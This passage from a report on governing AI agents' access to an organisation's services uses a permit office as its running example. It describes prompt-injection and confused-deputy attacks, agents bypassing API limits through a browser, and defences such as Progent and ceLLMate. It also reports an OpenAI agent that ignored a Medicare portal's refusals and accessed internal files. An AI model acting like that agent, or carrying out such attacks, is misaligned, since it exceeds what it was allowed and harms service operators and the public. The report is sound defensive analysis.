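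| Attack success with it | 1.0% on AgentDojo, 3.9% on ASB | None of the 12 |
| Effect on task completion | About the same, according to Shi and colleagues | Not measured |
| What it can't see | Harm done through text alone, actions in graphical interfaces, and an agent's built-in tools if the user installs Progent as a proxy | The content of permitted actions, where the data in a request came from, and WebSocket traffic (a continuous connection that some sites use for live updates) |

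The main Progent tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and software approved every new permission to imitate a careless user. When people reviewed the permissions on AgentDojo instead, no attacks succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most attacks even without Progent, and adding Progent cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. The office would therefore still benefit from such a system with a more resistant model, but less.

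Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes writing them. It also warns that planted text could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver would flag the new permission, but someone would still have to refuse it.

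Meng and colleagues used scripts because the existing attacks on GitLab were too weak to test a defence, succeeding less than 17% of the time against every model in their own trials. The scripts acted as a fully hijacked agent would, such as by deleting projects or stealing access tokens, when the user had only asked for a comment or an upvote on an issue. The task's permissions forbade all 12 actions, so the result shows that the extension enforces its rules, but not that the rules will always be right.

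In a separate test of choosing rules, three models picked the correct permissions in at least 94% of shopping, travel and software tasks. They were less reliable when a task also included a value such as a spending limit. In 32 shopping tasks of this kind, they got both the permissions and the values right in 26 to 31.

Both systems run on the agent's side. The permit office can use them for its own assistant, but it can't make a resident's agent use them. It could publish an agent sitemap for residents who install ceLLMate, but it would still need its own gateway.

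### A browser agent goes around the API

Suppose the office's API refuses cancellations from outside agents, but its website has a cancel button. The resident's agent can bypass the API's tiers by opening the website in her browser, where she is already logged in, and pressing the button. The website sends the cancellation with her session cookie, so the permit database processes it as her own request.

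The office can fix this by assigning the tier to the operation, whichever route the request takes. Cancellations from the website and the API would then go through the same gateway and require the same confirmation. This adds a step for residents who don't use agents, so the office might require confirmation only for consequential operations and accept that agents can change reminder settings through the browser.

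Browser makers can also help enforce tier boundaries. Google has introduced a system that limits which sites an agent may use and whether it may change anything there. But Meng and colleagues consider the system's choice between read-only and read-write access too coarse. An agent with write access to the permit office's site could cancel a permit when its task was only to change the reminders.

### The confused deputy

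An outside agent may also get the organisation's own agent to make a change for it. Suppose the office's assistant can refund up to £200 on any permit. Outside agents can't issue refunds themselves, but they can chat with the assistant.

1. A stranger's agent tells the assistant that the office charged twice for permit 4417. It asks for £60 to go to a new bank account.
2. The assistant looks up the permit, finds a £60 payment and believes the story.
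3. It calls the refund tool with its own token, which covers every permit.
4. The gateway sees the office's own agent, a valid token and an amount below £200. It pays the stranger.

Every check passed because the gateway checked the assistant's permissions instead of the stranger's. The stranger had no right even to read permit 4417, but the assistant used its own authority to act for him. This is called the confused-deputy problem, and it also affected the Amazon assistant that swapped a cheap order for an Xbox.

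The assistant should instead carry the permissions of whoever made the request. Podala Narasimha recommends that the gateway exchange the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The tools then allow only operations that both the requester and the assistant may perform. The stranger may read only his own permit, 5120, so the assistant can't refund permit 4417 for him, however convincing his agent is.

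This rule would also block honest refunds, because no resident may issue a refund to herself. The office could add a separate operation that lets a resident request a refund on her own permit and applies a fixed rule to the request. The rule might allow a refund only if the accounts show two payments, and only to the card that made them. The office shouldn't solve the problem by restoring the assistant's broad permissions.

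If the resident's own agent asks the assistant to cancel her permit, the chain includes a third party, and the assistant should have no more authority than that agent either. Song would check authority again each time one agent hands work to another. Under the strict version of the policy, the gateway would then find the outside agent and refuse the cancellation.

An assistant limited to the requester's permissions can still do harm that those permissions allow. Suppose an instruction planted in one of a resident's emails leads the assistant to cancel her permit. She has the right to cancel it, so the permission check won't stop the assistant, and the permit office still has to ask her to confirm.

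### Permitted calls that combine into harm

An agent can follow every rule and still do something its user never intended. Meng and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to check out a shopping cart if the total is under $50. It could check out two carts of $49 each and spend $98. To prevent this, their extension can count checkouts and allow only one.

However, the extension keeps its count in the browser, so an agent in another browser would presumably start again from zero. The permit office should keep a count for each resident on its server. The server should also decide on such requests one at a time, because otherwise it might check two simultaneous requests before counting either. Zhou and Zhang note the same condition for Bounded Agents, a research system that tracks an agent's history and budget to reject forbidden combinations.

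Different operations can also be harmful in combination. Suppose an agent changes the resident's phone number, which seems a minor edit, and then asks to change the bank account for her refunds. If the office sends the confirmation to the new number, whoever controls that number can approve the theft. The office could keep sending confirmations to the old number for ten days after a change. But a rule like this works only if someone has anticipated the combination and both requests pass through the gateway. If an agent reads the resident's address at the office and posts it on another website, the gateway can't detect the posting.

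A broader precaution doesn't require the office to list every combination in advance. Podala Narasimha draws on Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", according to which serious harm usually requires three things in one session:

- the agent reads untrusted text;
- it can reach sensitive data or take privileged actions;
- it can communicate with outsiders or change something.

Removing any one of these sharply limits what a hijacked agent can do. For example, an agent that reads both strangers' emails and residents' records could be required to get staff approval before sending messages or making changes.

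### Permissions that go stale

A permission may be valid when an agent makes a request but not when the change takes effect. Suppose the resident approves the cancellation on a Monday, and the ten-day wait begins. On Thursday the sale of her car falls through and she withdraws her approval. If the gateway checked her approval only on Monday, it will still cancel the permit, so it needs to check again immediately before the cancellation takes effect.

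Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may also continue delegated work after the agent that assigned the work has changed its plan. When the resident revokes her agent's access, the office should also cancel any access that the agent passed on. But an agent may serve several people. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that removes one link in a chain of delegation but lets a shared agent keep its access if another valid authorisation remains. Revocation can't recover a record that an agent has already copied.

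A spending limit can fail if the total being checked is even seconds out of date. To enforce a limit, the ceLLMate extension may have to read the cart's total from the page. If an agent adds another item and checks out before the page updates, the extension could approve the purchase based on the old total. Meng and colleagues slow the agent down so that the page has time to update. A shop or permit office can solve the problem more simply by calculating the total on its own server when it takes the payment.

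### The Medicare statistics portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents that the government released in November. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare website.

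The portal refused some of the agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or that it deleted anything.

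| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
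| 24 September | The government tells the public |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the government told the public 97 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government began to investigate why its systems had missed it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites.

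The boundary between the public statistics and the internal files on the same server failed. The agent's task needed only the statistics, which the first rule lets any agent read. Knowing who operated the agent wouldn't have protected the files, and no customer's mandate was involved.

A refusal works as a boundary only if the server enforces it on every route to the data. Otherwise, like robots.txt files, terms of use and tool annotations, it depends on the agent's willingness to stop. The permit office could publish its parking rules from a separate server that holds only public files and has no connection to the permit database. An agent that broke into that server would find no residents' records. The Australian government minister responsible for the portal has asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected open data platform.

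This is one incident involving an agent without the usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents ignore a refusal. But the operator of a public website can't choose which agents visit it, and some may have no safeguards.

In November the Australian government said it would require AI companies to report such incidents, and it plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). A reporting duty could shorten the 29 days or more that OpenAI took to notify the agency after documenting the breach. It would help less in the weeks before that, when OpenAI hadn't yet identified the breach. To catch an intrusion in that period, a service needs its own alarms, such as one that goes off when a visitor is refused several times and then opens a file outside the public folder.

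## How should an organisation decide which agents may do what?

A permit office, a shop or a bank can decide in five steps:

1. List the operations. For each one, write down the worst request it accepts and how much harm would remain after the organisation had reversed what it could.
2. Sort the agents into the four classes (organisation-controlled, a contracted partner's, a user's, and unidentified), and decide what proof of identity to ask of each.
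3. Set a default for each pair of operation and class: allow it, allow it once the user confirms, let the agent only prepare the request, or refuse.
4. State what evidence would earn an agent more access.
5. State what would end its access, and name the person who can end it.

The law or a supplier may already determine some of the answers. A bank in the European Union has to deal with licensed payment firms, and a shop that uses Shopify starts from Shopify's permission levels.

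The organisation also needs a default for operations it hasn't listed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks everything on a deny list, allows everything on a list of low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person for approval. That suits one employee with one agent, but staff at a permit office with thousands of callers would get so many requests that they would approve them without thinking. The permit office should therefore refuse anything unlisted.

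### A rule for setting the defaults

The office can set most defaults by comparing what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. It permits an operation for a class of agent if

*b* > *p* × *L* + *c*

where, for an average call:

- *b* is the benefit of letting the agent do it, compared with the next best way, such as the resident filling in the form herself;
- *p* is the chance that the agent does something wrong or unauthorised;
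- *L* is the loss that remains after the office has reversed what it can;
- *c* is the cost of checking the call, including any time the resident spends confirming it.

The figures in this table are invented:

| Operation by a user's agent | *b* | *p* | *L* | *c* | *p* × *L* + *c* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the resident's address | £3 | 0.2% | £400 | £0.30 | £1.10 | Permit |
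| Change her bank account for refunds | £3 | 0.2% | £5,000 | £0.30 | £10.30 | Refuse |
| Change her bank account after she confirms on a separate channel | £3 | 0.02% | £5,000 | £0.50 | £1.50 | Permit |

Rearranging the rule gives the highest error rate the office can accept, (*b* − *c*)/*L*, which is about 0.68% for the address but only 0.054% for the unconfirmed bank account. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a similar idea, the "delegation envelope", which is the set of actions an agent may take without asking. The more severe an action is, the more confident the system must be that the action is authorised.

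A confirmation lowers *p*, and a delay lowers *L*. If the ten-day wait and the notice suggested earlier expose nine out of ten wrong changes before the office pays into the new account, the average loss falls from £5,000 to £500. The expected cost is then £1.30 even without a confirmation, so the office could permit the change, provided the wait doesn't remove too much of the benefit.

A shop can use the same arithmetic to set a spending limit. If a purchase by a customer's agent brings a benefit of £3, costs 30p to check and goes wrong 1% of the time, the shop should ask for confirmation once the unrecoverable loss could exceed £270 ((£3 − £0.30) / 0.01). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a person if the cost is over such a limit, the action is irreversible, or the chance of success is too low.

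### How well the confirmation has to work

In the table, the confirmation cuts *p* to a tenth, which means the resident catches nine out of ten wrong requests. The office can tolerate a somewhat lower rate, but if checking costs 50p, *p* has to stay below 0.05%, so she still has to catch more than three quarters of them.

People may not be able to supervise agents reliably. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a model reviewed the actions for another group. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading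 private information.

Participants who set rules mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the actions the agent asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. By Yan's figures, about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with about 40% in the group that judged each action separately.

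If residents caught only 60% of wrong requests, as the more careful group did, *p* would be 0.08% and the expected cost would be £4.50, so the office would have to refuse the bank-account change after all.

The comparison is rough because some of the unrequested actions may have looked helpful to participants, and nobody's real money was at stake. A prompt that warns a resident about an unfamiliar bank account may also be easier to judge. The office could measure its own catch rate by showing volunteers a mix of correct and incorrect requests before it relies on the prompt.

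### When the office's own agent is the better choice

Suppose the office also runs an assistant with an error rate of *p*ₒ and a running cost of *r* per call. If the benefit and the cost of checking are the same for both agents, the assistant is better when

(*p* − *p*ₒ) × *L* > *r*

The errors it avoids must be worth more than it costs to run. Say the assistant makes half as many errors as outside agents and costs £30,000 a year. If it handles 50,000 calls, *r* is 60p. These figures are invented too, and the benefit is still £3 per call:

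| Operation | *L* | Expected cost with an outside agent | Expected cost with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address change | £400 | £1.10 | £1.30 |
| Bank-account change, confirmed | £5,000 | £1.50 | £1.60 |
| Bank-account change for a delivery firm with many permits, confirmed | £15,000 | £3.50 | £2.60 |

Only the delivery firm's case justifies reserving the operation for the assistant, because the outside agent costs more than the £3 benefit and the assistant costs less. For the other two, outside agents are slightly cheaper, and the office could offer both.

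Volume matters as much as accuracy. If the assistant handled only 5,000 calls a year, it would cost £6 per call, twice the benefit of any operation in the table. Reservation makes more sense for a large bank than for a small permit office because the bank can spread the cost of testing and running an agent over millions of calls. The comparison also changes if people value one agent more than the other, for example because they trust their own agent to compare offers.

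### Where the rule misleads

The office will rarely know *p*. If it watches an agent make *n* independent calls without an error, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, provided that it would have noticed any errors. It needs about 450 such calls to show that an agent is accurate enough to change addresses, and 6,000 for confirmed bank-account changes. The office would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

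An agent's error rate also depends on how often people attack it. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an agent that has read a planted instruction aimed at the office, and 3% of those agents obey, roughly the average success rate in the public contest described earlier. These attacks add only 0.003 percentage points to *p*. If they reach the agents behind one request in 20, they add 0.15 points. Thieves gain more from changing a bank account than from changing an address, so the worked cases, which give both operations the same *p*, probably understate the danger of the bank-account change.

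The rule also doesn't account for whether errors arrive one at a time or all at once. Two agents might each make 10,000 address changes a year. One makes 20 scattered mistakes, which cost £400 each, or £8,000 in total. The other normally makes none, but there is a 0.2% chance that a bad update makes it get all 10,000 wrong, which would cost £4 million. The expected loss is £8,000 for both agents, but the office could absorb only the scattered mistakes.

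A separate limit on large losses would tell the two agents apart. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which is about agents that act on stored memories, sets three conditions for going ahead:

- the expected loss is no higher than a set threshold;
- the chance of a loss above that threshold is no higher than a separate limit;
- acting costs no more than abstaining.

For example, the office could refuse any arrangement with more than a one-in-10,000 chance a year of losing over £100,000. The agent with the bad update would fail that test.

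For some harms, the office needs a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. If an agent gives a violent man his former partner's new address, the time it saves other residents doesn't make up for it. *Right-to-Act* (2026) calls its version "non-compensatory" because it allows an action only if the action passes every constraint.

The organisation may also leave out other people's losses. A shop gains from each extra sale, while the customer pays for a wrong purchase that she can't return. If the shop counts only its own losses, it will set *L* too low and permit too much.

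### Staged admission and caps

An office that doesn't know *p*, the probability that a change is wrong, can still limit its total loss. If each operator may make at most *N* changes a day and the office needs *d* days to notice a fault, it can lose at most *N* × *d* × *L* from one operator, even if every change is wrong. Here *L* is the loss from one wrong change.

The office can then admit an operator's agents in stages. This invented example is for address changes, with *L* at £400 and five days to notice a fault:

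| Stage | What the agent may do | Daily cap | Largest possible loss | What moves it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Fill in forms that residents check and submit | None needed | None from changes the agent makes | 450 forms in a row without a wrong address |
| Trial | Change addresses itself | 10 changes | £20,000 | 600 changes with no more errors than residents make themselves |
| Regular access | Change addresses itself | 100 changes | £200,000 | Not applicable |

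Noticing faults sooner limits the loss just as a lower cap does. If the office emailed each resident's old address and heard about faults within a day, the largest loss at the last stage would fall to £40,000.

The office can measure errors during the preparation stage, before they do harm, although a resident may not spot them all. An operator with few customers in the city might never fill in enough forms, so several cities could pool their results.

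A cap on each operator doesn't protect the office if many operators use the same model. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be copies of a single base model, and that layers of defence work well only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. The office should therefore also cap the total number of changes from all outside agents.

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) gives New South Wales government agencies similar advice about their own agents. They should begin with low-risk, "safe-to-fail" pilots that have little autonomy, and set exit criteria before they start. They should also record the current error rate, processing time and customer satisfaction. Without that baseline, the office couldn't tell whether an agent that gets 0.2% of addresses wrong makes more mistakes than residents who type their own.

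### When to withdraw access

The office should publish its conditions for withdrawal before it admits anyone, so that an operator can't argue about them after a failure. It could suspend an operator's access to an operation if:

- residents report five or more wrong address changes in a week in which the operator made 500;
- the agent makes a single bank-account change that the resident didn't authorise;
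- the operator changes the model or its safeguards without notice;
- the agent keeps trying to get around a refusal;
- the operator stops sharing logs that it had agreed to share.

The figure of five comes from the assumed error rate. At 0.2%, the office would expect one error in 500 changes, and if errors are independent, five or more would occur in a week only about once in five years. Five errors in a week are therefore good evidence that something has changed.

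The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend trust scores that fall when an agent behaves unusually. A score could help the office decide which operators to examine first, but thousands of correct address changes shouldn't outweigh one theft when the score is calculated.

Suspension has to cover work in progress. The office should revoke the operator's tokens, hold any changes still in their waiting period and ask the affected residents to confirm them again. Residents should still be able to make the changes themselves. If the operator fixes the fault, its agents can start again at the preparation stage.

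The same applies to an assistant that the office retires. The Australian Government warns agencies that an agent may keep its access, and even continue acting, if they don't shut it down securely and in time.

### Which agents may do what

For the permit office, the procedure might lead to these defaults:

| Kind of operation | Office's own agent | Contracted partner's agent | User's agent, identified | Unidentified agent |
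|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public read, such as the parking rules | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow, under a shared rate limit |
| Authenticated read of one person's record | Allow, for the person it is serving | Allow, with that person's permission | Allow, with that person's permission | Refuse |
| Reversible change, such as a new address | Allow | Allow after a trial, with a cap | Allow after a trial, with a cap | Refuse |
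| Consequential change that money can repair, such as a new bank account | Allow once the person confirms | Allow after a longer trial, once the person confirms | Allow after a longer trial, once the person confirms | Refuse |
| Change that nobody can fully repair, such as an immediate cancellation in a full district | Prepare only | Prepare only | Prepare only | Refuse |

Some of these cells need a defence.

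Blocking unidentified agents from reading public information would push some of them towards worse sources. Services Australia is instead adjusting how it manages and presents its public information so that outside AI tools can use it more easily, according to iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use*.

A partner's agent needs the resident's permission to make authenticated reads of her data, even if the partner has a contract with the office. The car-park company usually needs to know only whether a number plate has a valid permit, so the office can answer yes or no without sending her name and address.

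The strict policy would refuse reversible changes by a user's agent, such as a change of address. On the invented figures, each refusal would lose £1.90, which is the £3 benefit minus the £1.10 expected cost.

An unidentified agent may make reversible changes just as accurately as an identified one, but the office can't limit its own losses, because it can't set a cap for an operator it doesn't recognise or cut that operator off after a failure.

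Whether to let a user's agent make bank-account changes is the most finely balanced decision, because it depends on residents catching more than three quarters of wrong requests. Until the office has measured how many they catch, it should let these agents only prepare the change.

The third rule would let the office's own agent cancel permits, but controlling the agent doesn't help the office give back a place that another driver has taken. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to carry it out. If nobody answers an approval request in time, the system ends or holds the operation. The permit office should let an unanswered cancellation request lapse, since the resident then keeps her permit. If the office also adds the ten-day wait, it can stop a wrong cancellation before anyone loses a place, and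 agents could then cancel permits on the same terms as they change bank accounts.

### How this compares with government guidance

Digital NSW tells the owner of each agent to set three limits: what the agent may do, what needs human approval, and what only people may do. The owner must also prevent the agent from changing these limits. They closely match the first column of the matrix, where the office's own agent may act, act after confirmation or only prepare. Agencies should separately define the agent's permissions to read, write and delete. By default, one owner may be responsible for only three to five agents, so that somebody can keep track of each one. An office that admits outside agents could similarly make a named official responsible for each operator.

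The New South Wales guide is voluntary and covers only agents that agencies run themselves, but the state added binding rules in August 2026. *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that agencies must register every use of AI and refer high-risk uses to a review committee. The policy isn't mandatory for local government, so a city's permit office could legally run an assistant without following it. The policy also exempts software that follows fixed rules, which would presumably include the office's gateway but not its assistant.

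The federal counterpart is the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA) technical standard, which includes the controls described earlier. DTA (2026) announced its addendum on agents in June. The Australian Government requires agencies to give each agent its own identity and access rights, and recommends approvals for high-impact tools. Agencies must also monitor their agents continuously, which may include checking that each stays within its permitted scope.

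The guidance mentions external agents only briefly. The Australian Government suggests that one way for agencies to assign responsibility is to define who is accountable for data that flows to and from external agents, but it doesn't settle whether a citizen's agent may change her address. The two governments' guidance therefore supports the matrix's first column much better than the other three.

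The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is harder to reconcile with the expected-loss rule. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Under *b* > *p* × *L* + *c*, a large enough gain in efficiency can justify any loss. An office that takes the agencies' advice could use the rule only for operations it can reverse. Agents would then only prepare bank-account changes, unless the office delayed refunds long enough to correct a wrong change.
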